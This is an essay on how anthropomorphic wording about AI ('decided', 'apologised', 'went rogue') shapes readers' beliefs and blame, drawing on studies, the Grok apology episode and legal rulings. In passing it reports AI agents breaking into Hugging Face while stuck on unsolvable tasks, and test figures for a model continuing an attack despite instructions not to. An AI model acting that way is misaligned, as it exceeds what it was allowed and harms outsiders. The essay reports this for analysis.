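News writers rarely pair "AI" or "ChatGPT" with mental verbs such as "learns", "means" and "knows", according to SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?* (2026). Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues counted these pairings in more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries, and were surprised by how few they found. Critics often assume that news coverage is full of human-like language about AI. Jurnalul's *De ce supraestimăm inteligența artificială?*, a Romanian newspaper article, reports that the most common verb with "AI" was "needs", which appeared 661 times, while "ChatGPT knows" appeared 32 times.

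Even these numbers include some phrases that don't imply a mind. "AI needs data" describes a technical requirement, much as "the car needs petrol" does, while "AI needs to understand the real world" suggests something closer to a mind.

The counts don't show how often a reader of AI news would meet such phrases, because most of the 20 billion words are about other things. Searching for "AI" and "ChatGPT" would also miss a sentence like "the model decided to refuse" or "Claude wanted to help". According to Stanford University lecture slides, news headlines score higher than the scientific papers they cover on AnthroScore, an automatic measure of how far a text treats something as human. In a study also described in the slides, Myra Cheng and colleagues collected 12,000 metaphors for AI from the public in 2023 and 2024. Over that period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer.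 People increasingly compared AI to a friend or teacher rather than a search engine.

### Does human-like wording change what readers think?

Both sides of the dispute make claims about readers. Researchers have tested some of these claims by giving people different descriptions of the same system.

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote two short sales pitches, one human-like and one plain, for each of 16 invented products, such as self-driving vehicles and language tutors. The human-like pitches used verbs of thinking (such as "know" and "decide"), action or communication, or biological metaphors. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, with a human-like pitch for one and a plain pitch for the other, and chose the product they would trust more.

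If the wording made no difference, people would choose the human-like pitch half the time. When the question was about their own use of the product, they chose it in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51%. Chance could easily account for the extra percentage point.

The type of product seems to matter more than whether its maker writes that it "decides". In the first of two studies, people chose pitches with verbs of thinking 56.5% of the time, but all of those pitches were for recommendation systems and personal assistants. In the second study, the researchers used verbs of thinking for tutors and shopping apps instead, and the figure fell to 49.8%. The human-like pitches for recommendation systems and assistants now used verbs of action, and people chose them 55% of the time.

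*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested longer texts and a wider range of opinions. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages adapted from published articles. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, in either a human-like version or a plain one. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

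The researchers compared the two versions on 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, and whether it will replace workers. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers.

The participants didn't ignore what they read. Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, and afterwards they had a lower opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result for AI's effect on society was about 147,000 times as likely if reading the articles had changed people's views as if it hadn't.

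Hou and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of one reading session, and they don't claim that wording never matters. A small effect could add up over years of news. For language models taken separately, the evidence still favoured no effect on how much people blamed developers, but it was inconclusive on how much they blamed the AI itself.

A stronger message can change what people believe about AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) made three videos of up to five minutes based on Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as companions with intentions. They then asked 470 people, some of whom had watched no video, to rate from 1 to 7 how far language models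 had each of 40 mental capacities.

| | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video therefore made a modest difference, but it didn't persuade people that chatbots get tired. The researchers found a similar effect nine months later with 604 new participants.

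These results don't contradict Hou's. The companion video presented an argument that language models could be companions, while Hou and colleagues changed only the wording and tried to keep the content the same. A reader who already has a view of chatbots may pay little attention to the verb in a sentence about them but still respond to an argument.

Chen and colleagues' findings on trust complicate the advice to use tool language as the cautious choice. People who watched the tool video trusted the outputs of language models more than those who watched the companion video, averaging 4.77 out of 7 compared with 4.31. In the second study, participants answered factual questions with the help of an invented system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They gave the same answer as Theta about three times in four, whichever video they had watched. The machine video helped only when Theta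 contradicted itself. Its viewers then agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants overall. So explaining how a system works may help, while calling it a tool could make people trust it more.

### Does it change whom they blame?

Grammar can affect how much people blame one another. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment about a Mrs Smith, whose tablecloth caught fire as she reached for a napkin. Readers blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, when they read that she "toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled".

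Petersen and Almor tried something similar with a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I., whose advice had put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version of the text, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. The other version presented the chatbot more like an instrument and mentioned the company earlier and more often. 122 students rated how responsible the chatbot and the company were, from 1 to 100.

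| | Chatbot as agent | Chatbot as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the chatbot | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Responsibility of the company | 72.1 | 69.3 |

The averages hardly differ, and the company was held slightly more responsible when the chatbot was the agent. Petersen and Almor argue that averages are a poor guide because the ratings clustered around a few values, such as 0, 50 and 100. Their statistical model, which also accounted for the students' experience with AI, indicated that people with little experience blamed the chatbot more when it was the agent, and that this wording reduced the responsibility assigned to the company. This is weak evidence that saying "the AI decided" protects companies, because the study had so few participants and the effect on the company appears only in the model.

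Other studies show more clearly that people blame AI more when they see it as an agent, though they may not blame the company less. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants gave an AI system more responsibility for an artwork when the text described it as an artist than when it described it as a tool. Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, found in three studies that people who perceive a mind in AI are more likely to blame it for wrongdoing. What the system actually does can matter too. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed the person much more than the AI when the AI had little freedom to act.

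Catalini and Olson may still be right that Patel's essay drew attention away from OpenAI. A story about Alexander the Great leaves less room to discuss security staff, whatever readers would say if asked who was responsible. But that shift in attention depends on what the writer includes, and changing the verbs would not add the missing facts.

### The apology that xAI never made

In January 2026, human-like language led journalists into a factual mistake. Users had been getting Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualised images of women and girls. According to the journalist James Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Reuters asked xAI for a comment and got a stock reply, "legacy media lies", but Grok's account on X had posted what looked like a fuller statement. It expressed deep regret, admitted "a failure in safeguards" and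 said xAI was reviewing the matter.

Reuters put this in its story and headline, and later changed both. Other outlets adapted the story. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, CNBC that Grok was fixing the lapses, and The Guardian that xAI said it was working to improve its systems. xAI had issued no such statement. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and Grok had generated one.

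An apology clearly requires deciding in the strong sense, because someone has to take responsibility for it. Grok's text gave no reason to think that anyone at xAI had done so or was reviewing anything. Another user could presumably have asked Grok for a defiant refusal to apologise. "Grok apologised" correctly describes the character in the text, but readers will naturally take it as news about the company.

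Ball gives a second example, from a lawsuit in which publishers accuse Google of training its Gemini models on their books without permission. The publishers write in their complaint that Gemini "confirmed" that a novel by N. K. Jemisin was in its training data. A human author's admission of having read a book would be good evidence, but a model normally has no record of its training to consult, so Gemini might give the same confirmation for a book it had never processed. The lawyers could learn more by testing whether Gemini can reproduce long passages of the novel.

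### Who is answerable in law

Three rulings show how the law can deal with automated decisions without settling whether a machine has a mind.

The first involves SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. The score estimated the probability that she would keep up her payments. EU data protection law gives people special rights against decisions that seriously affect them and are based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision.

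The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when accepting or rejecting a customer. Otherwise the law would have a gap. The lender usually can't explain the score, and the agency that can explain it would have no duty to do so.

The court was using "decision" in something close to the weak sense, where deciding means fixing an outcome. It didn't require SCHUFA's formula to understand loans or care about the customer. But the legal duties fell on SCHUFA, the company, not on the formula. The ruling also fits the idea that setting the odds can matter more than the final step. If the refund company let a model's probability of fraud settle most claims, it could hardly avoid these duties by having an employee click "deny" each time.

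In February 2025, the same court ruled on what the customer can find out. The case concerned an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data produced the result, and that a mathematical formula alone isn't enough. It suggested that telling them how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough. An engineer looks for the same kind of answer when rerunning the refund system without one sentence of the customer's message.

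The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* arose from a chatbot's wrong answer. In 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page on the same website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused to pay.

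In February 2024, a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt. Air Canada had denied liability for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

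The tribunal didn't need to know how often the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada would want to know the rate to fix the problem, but Moffatt would have lost just as much if the wrong answer came up only once in a thousand conversations. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is a good model for describing such cases. "The chatbot promised a refund" is natural English and does no harm if the next sentence names the airline that has to pay it.

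### Advice on wording

Warnings about this kind of language are almost as old as the field. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who named part of a program UNDERSTAND and then assumed that it understood something. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and advised programmers to call that part "G0034" instead, then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

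McDermott's test works well for "decide". Suppose an engineer labels the sampler in the refund system DECIDE. If we rename it G0034, we can observe only that it takes a list of probabilities and a random number and returns a token, which nobody would call weighing up a claim. We have more reason to say that the network supplying the probabilities decides, because the probabilities change with the facts of the claim. His advice allows us to use the word once we have evidence for it.

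Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, who quote McDermott, go further. They want writers to describe what people use systems to do, and to say that a system is "good for" a task rather than "good at" it. They also object to putting the system "in the driver's seat" of a sentence, because this obscures the people who build and use it. In June they published a list of replacements, Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, which includes these:

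| Usual wording | Their replacement |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| chatbots are good at … | chatbots are good for … |
| goal | success condition |
| hallucination | undesirable output |
| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

The first replacement is an improvement, because the students did use ChatGPT and may not have got much assistance. Others lose information. "Undesirable output" could mean an invented court case, a rude joke or a poem that doesn't rhyme, whereas "hallucination", despite its faults, conveys that the system made something up. "False statement" would avoid both problems. "Success condition" is fine for a score that engineers set, but nobody had set the Hugging Face break-in as a condition for success.

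Bender and Inie say that human-like language promotes misplaced trust. Both worked on the 2024 experiment with sales pitches, which found no overall effect on trust. They could reply that a brief choice between imaginary products can't measure the effect of hearing such language every day, but there is still little evidence for this part of their case. Their point about accuracy doesn't depend on the claim about trust.

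Making people the subject of every sentence can also be inaccurate, which is the main weakness of their approach. "OpenAI used agents to hack Hugging Face" wrongly suggests that somebody at OpenAI planned the attack. "OpenAI ran agents without adequate safeguards, and the agents broke into Hugging Face" gives the company its share of the blame without implying that it ordered the attack. Shevlin's warning about tool language also applies here. A hammer does nothing when left alone, and someone who thinks of an agent in the same way may see no need to monitor it.

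Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) offers journalists a comparison between AI and a child. Its columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without asking her for the password, having learned on an earlier holiday that it was a surname and room number. She says it would be absurd to report that the child, who was just motivated and good at spotting patterns, had "escaped containment". The comparison is a good argument against "rogue" but a strange one against "decided", since the child certainly decided to go online.

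Navaroli also passes on the AP's more constructive advice, which is to report what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect. A journalist who followed this advice in the Grok case would have had to ask who was behind the apology. Replacing "apologised" with "output an apology" would not have corrected the claim that xAI was fixing the problem.

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology whom Ball interviewed, says that even experts have to work at this. She searches her drafts for every "AI" to check that she hasn't used it as a noun, and she writes that models "generate output" rather than "say" things. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, writing in the Los Angeles Times, suggests asking "How was that generated?" instead of "Why did you say that?" The new question is better if you ask an engineer, but a chatbot will respond to either one with more generated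 text, and rewording the question gives it no better access to the random numbers.

### When "random" misleads

Someone who wants to avoid the word "decided" may write that an output was a random glitch. The phrase sounds modest and technical, but it implies that the output was rare, that it followed no pattern, and that no one could have done much about it.

The break-in is a good test because language models do draw their tokens at random. According to Salvaggio's essay in Cybernetic Forests, the agents were working on a set of 898 puzzles, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved puzzles were about 22% of the set, but 93% of the puzzles that the agents discussed in their messages. So the misbehaviour was closely linked to whether OpenAI gave the agents tasks they were unlikely to complete, which was under its control. Salvaggio adds that because the agents were mostly copies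 of one model, running 1,200 of them gives a company 1,200 chances either to catch a mistake or to repeat it.

A low rate can also amount to a steady tendency. The refund system denied the claim about once in fifty runs, and any single denial depended on an unlucky draw. But if 100,000 customers sent in similar claims, the system would deny about 1,900 of them. Each of those customers might hear that the denial was a random glitch, although the company could have predicted the total quite accurately before the first claim arrived, just as an insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones.

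"Random" can also suggest that the options were equally likely, as in a coin toss. If a model refuses a request in 95% of runs, its refusal is predictable. "The model happened to refuse" would then be misleading, and "the model decided to refuse" would give readers a better idea of what to expect.

A writer can usually avoid both problems by giving the rate and the conditions. The table applies this to six common sentences. The figures for Mythos 5 come from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and the others are invented.

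| Sentence | What it implies | When it is accurate | A more exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model decided to refuse." | It favoured refusing and would probably do so again | It refuses in nearly every rerun, and relevant reasons change the rate | "The model refused in 19 of 20 reruns, but in only 2 of 20 when the user gave a good reason." |
| "It was a random glitch." | It was rare and followed no pattern | Reruns seldom repeat it, and no change to the request makes it common | "The system denied the claim in 3 of 200 reruns, and adding a receipt made no clear difference." |
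| "The AI denied her claim." | The software is answerable for the result | As shorthand, once readers know which company runs the system | "The company lets a model rule on claims, and the model denied hers in 8 of 20 reruns." |
| "The agent went rogue." | It rejected its instructions to pursue aims of its own | It breaks clear instructions and pursues the same aim in many different settings | "Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays, but in 3 of 25 with an instruction not to attack." |
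| "It's only a tool." | It does nothing that nobody asked for | Realistic tests turn up almost no actions that nobody requested | "In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 reached the last stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs." |
| "Grok apologised." | Somebody at xAI accepts responsibility | xAI has approved the statement | "Grok generated an apology when a user asked for one. xAI itself has not apologised." |
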